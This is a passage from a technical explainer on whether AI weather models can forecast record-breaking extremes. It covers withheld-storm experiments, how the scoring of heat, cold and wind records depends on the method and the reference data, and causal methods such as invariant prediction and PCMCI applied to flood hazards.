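A model could get this right by extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai to a stronger one, or by applying what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the team calls translocation. The training data contained many such storms between 20° and 50° north, the wettest with 126 mm in 12 hours.

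To test whether GraphCast had extrapolated from local storms or learned from similar storms elsewhere, researchers capped the rainfall of the storms elsewhere at 30 mm in 12 hours, left the Dubai data alone, and trained GraphCast further on the edited data. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm. The cap should have made little difference if GraphCast had been extrapolating from local storms. The model still predicted the pressure pattern correctly, and its global scores over 72 other forecasts hardly changed.

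This is good evidence that GraphCast relied on distant storms, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. The cyclone experiment removed examples, whereas the cap replaced them with false ones, in which air as wet as Dubai's produced no more than 30 mm of rain. A network capable of extrapolating might have learned from those false examples not to predict heavier rain. Removing the storms and retraining GraphCast from scratch would be a cleaner test, but the team judged it too expensive.

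A model can still underpredict heavy rainfall when its training data includes similar storms. The team took the five wettest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, each with roughly 90–100 mm in 12 hours, which is below the training maximum of 126 mm. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. Smoothing may account for part of the shortfall.

In October 2026 the University of Chicago publicised work on this theme in the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. The longer version of the headline adds "by Learning from Other Regions", a qualification that matters to flood agencies. Learning from other regions is most useful where local records are short, as in much of Africa, but it does not offer the same help with an event stronger than anything of its kind anywhere in the training data.

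### Other architectures and smaller gaps

The cyclone experiment shows that one network, trained in the usual way, did not extrapolate from Category 1–2 cyclones to Category 5. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it was publicly available and needed little computing power to train. They expect other AI weather models to share the weakness, because these also learn to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one. Messori and colleagues describe a much simpler test from 2019 that fits this expectation. It used the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that behave chaotically. A neural network reproduced the system almost perfectly after training on all of it, but did very poorly on any part left out of training. Neither result shows how a newer ensemble model would handle an unseen cyclone, and other hazards may be easier to learn from weak examples.

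Withholding data tests a way of training, not the finished model, because the version that goes into service normally learns from every available storm. The Full version of FourCastNet can forecast many Category 5 cyclones, but we don't know how it would handle one somewhat stronger than any in its record. That step beyond the training data may be smaller than the one the team imposed, which matters because NoTC was able to go a few hectopascals beyond its own training range, though no further.

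*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* noted that nobody had yet shown a generative model producing physically realistic extremes beyond its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) addressed this with StormGen, a generative model of rainfall. Its developers withheld from training the 96 most extreme storm periods, judged by duration and peak intensity together, including Hurricane Harvey. They then generated 32 versions of each from its initial rainfall, and many went beyond the training data in duration and intensity. But StormGen also received a signal that the storm belonged to an extreme type, whereas FourCastNet had to predict intensification from the state of the atmosphere alone. Producing storms in the right range is also easier than forecasting how a particular storm will develop.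 *Beyond the record* (2026) uses real record-breaking events to dispute the claim that AI probabilistic weather forecasts generally fail beyond historical extremes.

If missing examples cause the failure, developers could supply them. Hassanzadeh reports in *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* that a few very rare events simulated with a physics-based model can be enough to retrain an AI model to forecast such events accurately. Because the retrained model has seen those simulated events, it needs to be tested on a new set of events withheld from training.

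## Scoring forecasts of record-breaking events

A tester can wait for the weather to break a record and then score a model whose training ended earlier, instead of withholding the largest events from training. This needs no retraining, and it tests the finished model. In 2026, three teams did this for heat. One found in April that physics-based forecasts beat AI forecasts on records, and the other two found the opposite in October. The October teams tested a different kind of AI model, but they also scored it differently, which explains much of the disagreement.

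### The records of 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted a record whenever conditions in 2020 were hotter, colder or windier than any in the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 for the same land grid cell and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records come from far fewer weather events, because each cell and time is counted separately and one heatwave covers many cells for days.

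The team compared three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's single physics-based forecast, HRES. Over all cases in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Two days ahead, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data, while HRES's errors grew much less. The results for 2018 were similar.

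Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, which would fit FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones withheld from its training. But underprediction that grows with the margin by which an event breaks the record is weak evidence of a limit on what the models can predict, because even a perfect forecast can show this pattern.

### Why a perfect forecast falls short on extremes

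Let X be a forecast and Y the outcome, both measured as departures from normal, and let ε be an error independent of the forecast:

Y = X + ε.

Suppose all three are normally distributed around zero, Y has variance 1 and ε has variance 0.2. X is then a perfect mean forecast: whatever value it gives, the outcomes that follow average out to that value. Now keep only the cases in which the outcome exceeded a threshold t. In these cases, ε tends to be positive, because a push upwards helps an outcome over the threshold. For normal variables, the average error at an outcome of y is

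E[ε | Y = y] = y × Cov(ε, Y)/Var(Y) = 0.2y.

The forecast's average shortfall in the selected cases is therefore

E[Y − X | Y > t] = 0.2 × E[Y | Y > t] = 0.2 × φ(t)/(1 − Φ(t)),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution. Outcomes above 2 average 2.37, so the forecast falls short by 0.47. Outcomes above 3 average 3.28, and the forecast falls short by 0.66. The shortfall grows with severity even though this forecast has no ceiling and nobody could improve it with the same information.

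A forecaster judged only on extremes can therefore gain by exaggerating. In this example, adding 0.47 to every forecast cuts the mean squared error for outcomes above 2 from 0.39 to 0.16, but raises it over all outcomes from 0.20 to 0.43. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They simulated weather that was less predictable than in this example, and a forecaster who added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Over all cases, this forecaster's mean squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for a perfect forecaster. On the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the exaggerating forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

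One solution is to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. When the perfect forecast exceeds 2, its average error is zero. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to compare HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. But this comparison covers far fewer cases and leaves out every record that either model failed to forecast. The team also compared precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) and recall (the share of actual records that the model forecast). Together, these measures account for false alarms, and HRES did better on both.

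The derivation also doesn't explain why HRES fell short by less than the AI models. A single physics-based run equal to X plus its own random error, also with variance 0.2, would vary as much as real weather. For outcomes above 2, its average shortfall would be 0.47, the same as the mean forecast's, and its root-mean-square error would be 0.77, against 0.62 for the mean forecast. Realistic variability alone therefore doesn't make a forecast score better on records, so HRES must have had some other advantage. The data used to score it are part of the explanation.

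### Scores that count every case

A fairer test keeps the cases in which no record fell and applies a proper score to all of them. The simplest is the Brier score, which for one event is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Lower is better, and the minimum is at p = q, so a forecaster who exaggerates can expect a worse score.

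The Brier score takes no account of how far the outcome went beyond the threshold. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does, by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the actual outcome y is no higher than z, and 0 otherwise. The score has the same units as the variable, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. To focus on extremes, the threshold-weighted CRPS integrates only over values of z from a chosen threshold u upward, such as the old record.

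As an invented example, suppose the local record is 40 °C and an ensemble of four members forecasts 38, 39, 41 and 43 °C. The temperature reaches 42 °C. Half the members exceeded the record, so the Brier score is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The threshold-weighted CRPS has three parts:

- From 40 to 41 °C, half the members lie below and the outcome lies above, which adds 0.5² × 1 = 0.25.
- From 41 to 42 °C, three-quarters of the members lie below, which adds 0.75² × 1 = 0.5625.
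- From 42 to 43 °C, the outcome lies below but one member in four lies above, which adds 0.25² × 1 = 0.0625.

The total is 0.875 °C. Including the stretch below 40 °C would add 0.3125 °C, giving an ordinary CRPS of 1.1875 °C. If the temperature had reached only 37 °C, the threshold-weighted score would have been 0.5² × 1 + 0.25² × 2 = 0.375 °C. This is the penalty for a false alarm, and it comes from the probability the forecast had placed above the record. When Lerch and colleagues applied a threshold-weighted CRPS to their simulation, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the exaggerating one 0.575.

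A forecast can get a better proper score than another and still give probabilities that are too high or too low. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) sets out a separate check for extremes. Its occurrence ratio divides the number of events that passed a threshold by the number the forecasts implied. If forecasts gave 100 cases a 6% chance each, they implied six events. If nine happened, the ratio is 1.5 and the probabilities were too low. The check also tests whether the severity of the events that passed the threshold was distributed as forecast. A ratio of 1 is not enough to show that forecasts are useful, because forecasting the long-run frequency every day will also achieve it without identifying the days when an event is more likely.

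### AI ensembles and the records of 2022

Both October studies applied these scores to ensembles. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) covers two Google systems, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues) covers WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast.

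| | Zhang and colleagues | Wessel and colleagues | *Beyond the record* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Three deterministic | Two ensembles | Four ensembles |
| Physics-based rival | HRES | ECMWF's ensemble | ECMWF's ensemble |
| Test year | 2020, repeated for 2018 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Extremes | Heat, cold, wind | Heat | Heat, cold, wind |
| Years that set the old record | 1979–2017 | 1979–2017 | 1979–2021 |
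| Grid spacing | 0.25° | 0.25° | 1.5° |

Wessel and colleagues found that, for forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and operational GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, so a forecaster relying on it would have had no sign that temperatures could go that high. For WeatherNext 2, the share was 9–17%. Records happened 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted and 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted.

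Weather services seldom issue raw ensemble output, so the team also tested the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Judged on missed records alone, the corrected ensemble matched WeatherNext 2, missing only 9–16%. But its Brier score was only 14% better than the raw ensemble's, because it missed so few records partly by spreading its forecasts too widely. Records happened only 0.72 times as often as its forecasts implied.

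In *Beyond the record*, all four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat and cold. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS, with the threshold set at the old record, was 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. By ten days, the lead on heat had shrunk to 2–10%. For wind, three of the AI ensembles were 16–19% better two days ahead, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse.

The study then moved the threshold beyond the old record r, to r + ks, where s is the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's extreme. At k = 2, the two-day advantage on heat rose to 55–62%. But only 28 of about 4.8 million cases exceeded this heat threshold, and neighbouring cells may belong to the same heatwave, so this figure is much less certain than the one at the old record. For wind at k = 2, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble ten days ahead. Only ArchesWeatherGen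 stayed ahead of the ensemble on wind at every threshold and lead time.

A model may have trained on events as extreme as a local record. According to *Beyond the record*, the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the public forecasts for 2022 had trained on data through 2021. Wessel and colleagues counted any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record, so if they used the same version, some of their records may have been no hotter than days in its training data. *Beyond the record* avoids this problem by extending the baseline through 2021. In either study, a model may also have trained on similar heat in other places, just as GraphCast had trained on rain elsewhere that was similar to Dubai's.

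These results do not extend to every AI ensemble. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made 50-member ensembles from three deterministic models, including GraphCast and FuXi, by slightly altering the initial conditions. They tried four methods, ranging from random noise to patterns along which errors grow fastest. All four narrowed the gap with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but that ensemble still did better, as did an AI model trained to produce probabilities. The choice of model affected performance more than the method of altering the initial conditions.

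Deterministic models may still provide useful information about records, even when the temperatures they forecast are too mild. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each single forecast for 2020 into a set of probabilities before scoring it. The method assumes only that a higher forecast shifts the distribution of outcomes upward. A model that is always two degrees too cool on hot days is therefore not penalised, as long as it ranks the days correctly. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, including at record thresholds.

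Biegert and colleagues fitted the probabilities to the same 2020 outcomes they used for scoring, so their scores measure what a forecaster might extract from a model under ideal conditions. Their method assigns probability only to outcomes in the data it was fitted to. A forecaster who fitted it to past years at one location would therefore give a new record there zero probability.

### Better scores from fewer false alarms

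Records are so rare that most of the cases behind a tail score are ones in which nothing happened. A model can improve its score a great deal on these cases alone. Take ten days on which a record fell and 100 on which the weather came close. Model P gave each record a 50% chance and each near miss 20%. Model Q gave them 40% and 10%. Their summed Brier scores are

P: 10 × 0.5² + 100 × 0.2² = 6.5

Q: 10 × 0.6² + 100 × 0.1² = 4.6.

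Q scores 29% better, although it gave every record a lower chance than P did. The improvement is real, because a town that acts when the forecast chance reaches 15% would be warned of all ten records by either model, but would get 100 false alarms from P and none from Q. If the town instead acts at 45%, P would warn it of all ten records and Q of none. The better model for a town therefore depends on its cost–loss trigger.

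*Beyond the record* separates improvement in cases where a record fell from improvement in those where none did. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain at the old record came from cases where no record fell, compared with 54–58% for the other three AI ensembles. At k = 2, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted score was 61% better than the physics-based ensemble's over all cases, but its ordinary CRPS was 18% worse on the 28 exceedances. Much of the 61% gain came from errors by the physics-based ensemble, which forecast such heat 8.3 times as often as ERA5 recorded it. The comparison on the 28 exceedances is also inconclusive, because selecting cases by their outcome favours a model that forecasts too many extremes.

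The result was clearer for cold records. At k = 2, with 203 exceedances, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on the exceedances themselves. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score on them was 0.38 °C, about half the physics-based ensemble's 0.74 °C.

### When the reference data change the ranking

Testers score global forecasts against a dataset of what actually happened, usually either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, from which HRES starts. The operational analysis for 2022 came from a newer version of ECMWF's model on a grid of about 9 km, while ERA5 uses an older version at 31 km. The two datasets differ most over mountains and coasts, and far more on records than on ordinary days. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

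Zhang and colleagues followed a common convention and scored each model against its own data, so the AI models trained on ERA5 were compared with ERA5, and HRES with the operational analysis. *Beyond the record* redoes the comparison on a coarser grid and scores every model against the same data. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of forecasts made two days ahead for records identified in ERA5 in 2020, in °C for heat and metres per second for wind.

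| Record and reference | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, against ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat, against the operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind, against ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind, against the operational analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

Each pair of rows scores the same forecasts on the same selected records. For heat, all three AI models beat HRES when scored against ERA5 and lose to it when scored against the operational analysis. Scoring each model against its own data compares HRES's 0.87 with GraphCast's 1.42, which makes the physics-based model look clearly better. The ranking reverses in the same way for cold records. For wind, HRES beats the AI models against both datasets, so the April finding is more robust for wind than for temperature.

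When cases are selected by the forecast, the ranking of the models still depends on the reference data. In the 1,716 cases where GraphCast and HRES both forecast a heat record, GraphCast had a smaller error than HRES against ERA5 (1.07 °C compared with 1.31 °C) but a larger one against the operational analysis (1.09 °C compared with 0.90 °C).

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and ran a separate test. They identified records in the operational analysis and scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against it. HRES still performed better than both. Fine-tuning should have helped GraphCast, because Google had trained the operational version on these analyses for 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year. But the choice of reference may also have helped HRES, which starts from this analysis and shares much of its physics.

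The October results on ensembles also depend on the reference. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis as the reference, and both of their AI ensembles start from it. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records three days ahead, though the AI ensembles were still better 12 hours later, when it was daytime over most land. By contrast, an earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 but did worst of all against the operational analysis. In *Beyond the record*, the three ensembles trained on ERA5 mostly lost their lead on heat at the old record when the reference changed to the operational analysis, although they generally recovered it at greater depths.

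The choice of reference data may also explain why the two studies disagree about the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, whereas *Beyond the record* found that it forecast far too many at k = 2. Both studies took their thresholds from ERA5, but they did not both take their outcomes from it. A model whose climate is slightly warmer than ERA5's in some region will cross ERA5's old records there too easily, and so will an analysis made with a similar model. The extra crossings count as hits when scored against that analysis but as false alarms when scored against ERA5.

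Weather stations provide a more independent test, because neither AI ensemble trained directly on their measurements. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 stations, using each station's own past records as thresholds. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's after 72 hours and 19% better after 84, while operational GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. This is the best evidence that the AI ensembles' lead on heat records is not just a product of the reference data. Still, 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. This is probably partly because a forecast for a grid cell describes an average over many kilometres, while a thermometer measures one spot.

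In the same study, HRES was warmer than the mean of ECMWF's own ensemble for more than 80% of heat records, which may also help explain its success in the April comparison. Wessel and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging, which mutes extremes in a mean but not in a single run. Averaging can't be the whole reason, because if HRES were simply one more plausible run, it would be warmer than the mean about half the time, on record days as on others. The physics-based ensemble was probably too cool on these days, and HRES, with its finer grid, was closer to an analysis made on that same grid.

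### What the peer-reviewed studies support

Messori and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that physics-based models still forecast records better, but they did not consider either October study. They searched the literature on 30 October and excluded preprints, which also ruled out Biegert and colleagues' paper. Only a few of the papers they reviewed deal explicitly with records, and almost all the tests used deterministic models trained on squared error. Of the papers reviewed, only Zhang and colleagues' includes a systematic global comparison.

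The other evidence in the review comes from single events, and in much of it AI models placed the event well but underestimated its strength. In July 2021, rain in Henan, China, broke the national hourly record. GraphCast placed the rain better than HRES did and, when started a few days ahead, also followed its development better, but it underestimated the total even when started as the rain began. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the American High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models timed the front better than the operational physics-based models, but they did not reproduce its sharp edge. In the only ensemble result among the review's record cases, however, an AI ensemble called GenEPS gave better probabilities for the June 2023 heatwave in northern China than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, although the average forecast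 of each was too cool in the north-east.

The October studies provide some of the independent tests that AI ensembles have lacked. They come from university teams that did not build the models, whereas developers ran many of the earlier tests. Their evidence on heat records outweighs the review's conclusion, but only for ensembles trained to give probabilities. The review's conclusion still has support for peak winds, because HRES did better on observed wind records with either reference and the results for ensembles are mixed.

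None of the three studies of record-breaking events covers rainfall or river flow. Zhang and colleagues left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. Near-surface temperature also varies smoothly over large areas, so it provides far more cases than cloudbursts or cyclones do. A flood agency should therefore not treat the results on heat as evidence about floods.

### A scoring procedure

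The procedure below combines the review's recommendations with lessons from the 2026 dispute. The tester should write down the first three steps before seeing any results.

1. Set the thresholds from past data for each place and season. Include every year on which any of the models trained, so that a record is at least locally new to all of them. Report ordinary extremes and records separately.
2. Compare like with like. Start all the models from the same initial conditions and score ensembles against ensembles. If the service will correct the forecasts statistically, correct all of them in the same way, using earlier years only.
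3. Choose reference data independent of every model, such as river gauges or weather stations, and name a second reference for comparison. If the ranking reverses between them, report both results and do not declare a winner.
4. Score every forecast issued, including those for days on which nothing happened. Use the Brier score for whether the event occurred, the threshold-weighted CRPS for its severity, and the ordinary CRPS to catch a model that does well on extremes but badly on everything else.
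5. Split each tail score into the part from records and the part from other cases, to find out whether an improvement came from better warnings or fewer false alarms.
6. Check the probabilities with the occurrence ratio, and state which way up it is, because *Beyond the record* divides forecasts by observations and Wessel and colleagues do the reverse. Report the share of records beyond every ensemble member next to the number of false alarms.
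7. Count separate storms or heatwaves as well as grid cells. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole events or blocks of days. Wessel and colleagues used blocks of five days, about as long as a weather system lasts.
8. Apply the trigger from the statement of use, and count the hits, misses and false alarms it would have produced. If too few events remain at the severity that matters, record that the test could not settle the question.

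## What learning causes can and cannot protect against

A model can score well on every past event, even record-breaking ones, by relying on a relationship that later stops holding, such as the link between ozone and temperature that Kelp and colleagues describe. Some researchers therefore want hazard models to learn what causes an event, because a cause should have the same effect when other conditions change. The theory is sound but covers only some kinds of change, and a model restricted to causes usually forecasts less accurately while conditions stay the same.

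### A flood as a causal diagram

A causal diagram draws an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A simple, invented one for a river flood has these arrows:

- storm → rain, and storm → wind at the coast
- wet season → rain, and wet season → soil wetness
- rain, soil wetness and dam releases → flood severity
- flood severity and the state of the phone network → emergency calls

Strong wind at the coast predicts floods inland because the same storm brings both. The storm is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other. If someone could set the wind and leave everything else alone, the river would not change. Statisticians write the chance of a flood on days when the wind is strong as P(flood | wind), and the chance if someone imposed a strong wind as P(flood | do(wind)), where "do" marks an intervention.

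Confounding can also distort the effect of a real cause. Suppose flood severity is rain plus soil wetness, Y = C + H, but the model sees only the rain. A regression then gives rain a coefficient of

1 + Cov(C, H)/Var(C).

If the soil is on average half a unit wetter for each extra unit of rain, the model learns a coefficient of 1.5 for rain. When a summer cloudburst falls on dry ground, that association no longer holds, so the model overestimates the effect of each extra unit of rain by half.

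### The case for causal models in early warning

Reichstein and colleagues argue that early-warning systems should use causal AI. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, so they may ignore a causally important input if a simpler, irrelevant one predicts the training data. Some climate hazards also have no past examples for them to learn from.

They also argue that learning causes would help with decisions, because an emergency manager wants to know what would happen under each available course of action. A hurricane forecast would be more useful if it showed how an evacuation would change the number of people harmed, allowing for congested roads and limited shelter space. A model can predict these effects only if it represents what the evacuation would cause.

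The article proposes a research programme but does not test a causal warning system. Developers would first train AI models to imitate existing physics-based systems. Because the mechanisms in those systems are known, developers could check whether the AI had recovered them before moving on to observations. Reichstein and colleagues also suggest building known physical laws into the models and training them on many climates at once. Training on many climates requires no causal knowledge, and it seems to be what helped GraphCast with the Dubai storm.

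### When it pays to ignore a useful signal

Causal methods rely on an idea called invariance. Each variable in the diagram has its own mechanism, which produces it from its direct causes and some random noise. A broken phone network changes how many people reach the emergency services, but not how rain becomes a flood. The distribution of flood severity given all its direct causes therefore stays the same when the network breaks, as long as nothing has altered the flood's own mechanism.

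An invented example shows what the idea is worth. Leave out soil and dams, and let flood severity Y depend on rain C, while the volume of emergency calls S depends on severity:

Y = C + N, with Var(N) = 1

S = Y + M, with Var(M) = 0.25.

An agency wants to estimate the severity of a flood already under way. The best prediction from rain and calls together is 0.2C + 0.8S. Its error is 0.2N − 0.8M, which has a variance of

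0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × Var(M) = 0.2.

Predicting from rain alone leaves an error equal to N, which has a variance of 1. Adding the calls as a predictor reduces the squared error by 80%, even though they are an effect of the flood rather than a cause.

Now suppose the phone network partly fails and the calls become a noisier guide.

| Noise variance in the calls | Rain and calls, original weights | Rain alone | Rain and calls, weights refitted |
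|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.8 |

The two fixed rules have the same average error when the noise variance is 1.5, six times its original value. Below 1.5, the model that uses only the cause has the higher error, even though conditions have changed. If the variance is 0.25 in most floods but 4 when the network fails, the original rule still has the lower average error unless the network fails in more than a third of all floods. However, the network is most likely to fail in the worst floods, when a bad estimate does the most harm.

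The last column shows that the calls still carry information after the failure, and that the damage comes from giving them too much weight. An agency that knows when the network is down can switch to a second set of weights or to the rain-only rule, so a causal model is most useful to an agency that would not know about the failure.

### Beyond the observed range

Invariance means that the same rain on the same ground will have the same effect tomorrow as in the training data. It does not establish the effect of rainfall amounts absent from those data. Suppose the soil in a valley absorbs half of the first 80 mm of rain and nothing after that. For C mm of rain, the runoff in mm is then 0.5C up to 80 mm and 40 + (C − 80) above it. A model trained only on storms below 80 mm can learn the first formula perfectly but has no evidence of the second. Applying the first formula to a 140 mm storm,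 it would predict 70 mm of runoff instead of the correct 100 mm.

The model in this example uses the right cause and the mechanism never changes, but the forecast is still 30% too low. FourCastNet's failure on Category 5 cyclones raises the same problem, since those storms obey the same physics as the weaker ones it trained on. To forecast such events, a model needs more than a list of causes, such as a physical law that fixes the shape of the relation between cause and effect, or examples from elsewhere or from simulations.

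### Finding causes by comparing environments

Drawing the diagram requires knowledge that forecasters may not have. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned invariance into a way of finding causes from data. It needs data from several environments, meaning sets of conditions that differ in some way, such as separate river basins or wet and dry decades. The procedure, invariant causal prediction, has four steps:

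1. Label each observation with its environment.
2. For every subset of the candidate inputs, fit a model of the outcome and test whether the same coefficients and the same error variance suit all the environments.
3. Keep every subset that passes.
4. Report as causes only the inputs that appear in all the subsets that passed.

The complete set of true causes should pass with high probability, so an input that appears in every passing subset is very likely a cause.

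Suppose that in the emergency-calls example, the phone network works in one environment and has failed in the other. Any subset that includes the calls fails the test, because the best weight on them differs between the two environments. Rain alone passes, but if the rain was similar in both environments, the empty subset passes too, since flood severity then has the same distribution in each. No input then appears in every passing subset, so the procedure reports no causes. To identify rain as a cause, it needs environments where the rain differs too.

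Returning no causes is at least a cautious failure. The method's assumptions can also be false. A new dam changes the mechanism that produces floods, and unmeasured soil wetness can make the relation between rain and flooding differ from basin to basin. In either case, even the true causes may fail the test. The number of subsets to search also grows quickly with the number of candidate inputs, and 20 inputs already have more than a million subsets.

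### Choosing how much change to guard against

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2021, aims at stable predictions and does not try to name the causes. The user picks an anchor, an observed variable that shifts the system from outside, such as the basin a measurement comes from. Let R be the prediction error and E[R | A] its average within one basin. The method then chooses coefficients that minimise

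E[(R − E[R | A])²] + γ E[(E[R | A])²].

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises a model more heavily for being too high in some basins and too low in others. The resulting model has the lowest possible worst-case error over shifts of the kind the anchor produced in training, up to a size that grows with γ. A user who chooses a larger γ therefore protects against larger shifts but loses some average accuracy.

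The guarantee assumes linear relations and changes that add a fixed amount to some variables, so it does not cover a phone failure that makes calls noisier. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) relaxes these conditions. Its method needs only two environments in which the data have finite variances and covariances, without an anchor or a linear mechanism. The method minimises the average error over both environments plus γ/2 times a penalty based on how much the error differs between them.

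The emergency-calls example shows the effect. For a rule that puts weight c on the calls and 1 − c on the rain, the squared error is (1 − c)² + c²Var(M). With noise variances of 0.25 and 4 in the two environments, the average error is (1 − c)² + 2.125c², and the difference is 3.75c². The best weight on the calls is then

c = 1/(3.125 + 1.875γ).

The weight on the calls is 0.32 at γ = 0, 0.20 at γ = 1 and 0.08 at γ = 5, and approaches zero as γ grows. The method moves smoothly from ordinary regression to the causal answer, which uses rain alone. But if the network had worked in both environments, the penalty on the calls would vanish and their weight would stay at 0.8 for any γ. No choice of γ protects against a kind of change that never appeared in training. Berarducci and colleagues also show that the end point is causal only under further invariance conditions, and they tried the method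 on gene and laboratory data, not on hazards.

### Finding causes in time series

Hazard records are usually time series, which offer a further clue, because a cause comes before its effect. PCMCI, a method developed by the computer scientist Jakob Runge and colleagues, uses this in two steps:

1. For each variable, treat every variable at earlier times as a possible cause, then discard any whose link disappears once the algorithm accounts for the others.
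2. Test each remaining link again while accounting for the likely causes of both variables, so that two slowly changing series do not appear linked merely because each resembles its own recent past.

The usual test is partial correlation, the correlation between two variables that remains after removing what a third explains. Suppose coastal wind has a correlation of 0.5 with rain and 0.4 with flooding, and rain has a correlation of 0.8 with flooding. The partial correlation between wind and flooding given rain is proportional to 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0, so the algorithm drops wind.

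PCMCI assumes that the data include every common cause, that causal links and their time lags stay the same throughout the record, and that measurements are frequent enough to catch the delay between cause and effect. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that the data at hand seldom allow an analyst to validate the output of a causal search, so it is hard to check whether PCMCI has found the right links.

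Rivers are an exception, because a map shows which gauge lies upstream. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) used this to test several methods on flow data from more than 1,000 German stations, recorded every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023. Each method had to recover the links within small groups of stations. The score was the chance of ranking a true link above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On randomly chosen groups of five in eastern Germany, PCMCI scored 0.65. A simple rule that the river with less water flows into the one with more scored 0.75, and a basic linear forecasting test scored 0.80. PCMCI beat the simple rule on some other kinds of group, such as those that mixed stations from two unconnected rivers.

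The team also tested 42 stations affected by the September 2024 flood on the Elbe. PCMCI scored 0.69 on a month with almost no rain but only 0.60 on the month of the flood. Stein and colleagues suspect two main difficulties in river data, both of which violate PCMCI's assumptions. Water travels faster when the river is high, so the lag between stations changes. Rain also falls on several stations at once, and the methods had no rainfall data, so the weather was a hidden confounder. These problems are likely to be worst during a flood, when a warning service would most need the links to be right.

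### Tests on hurricanes and rivers

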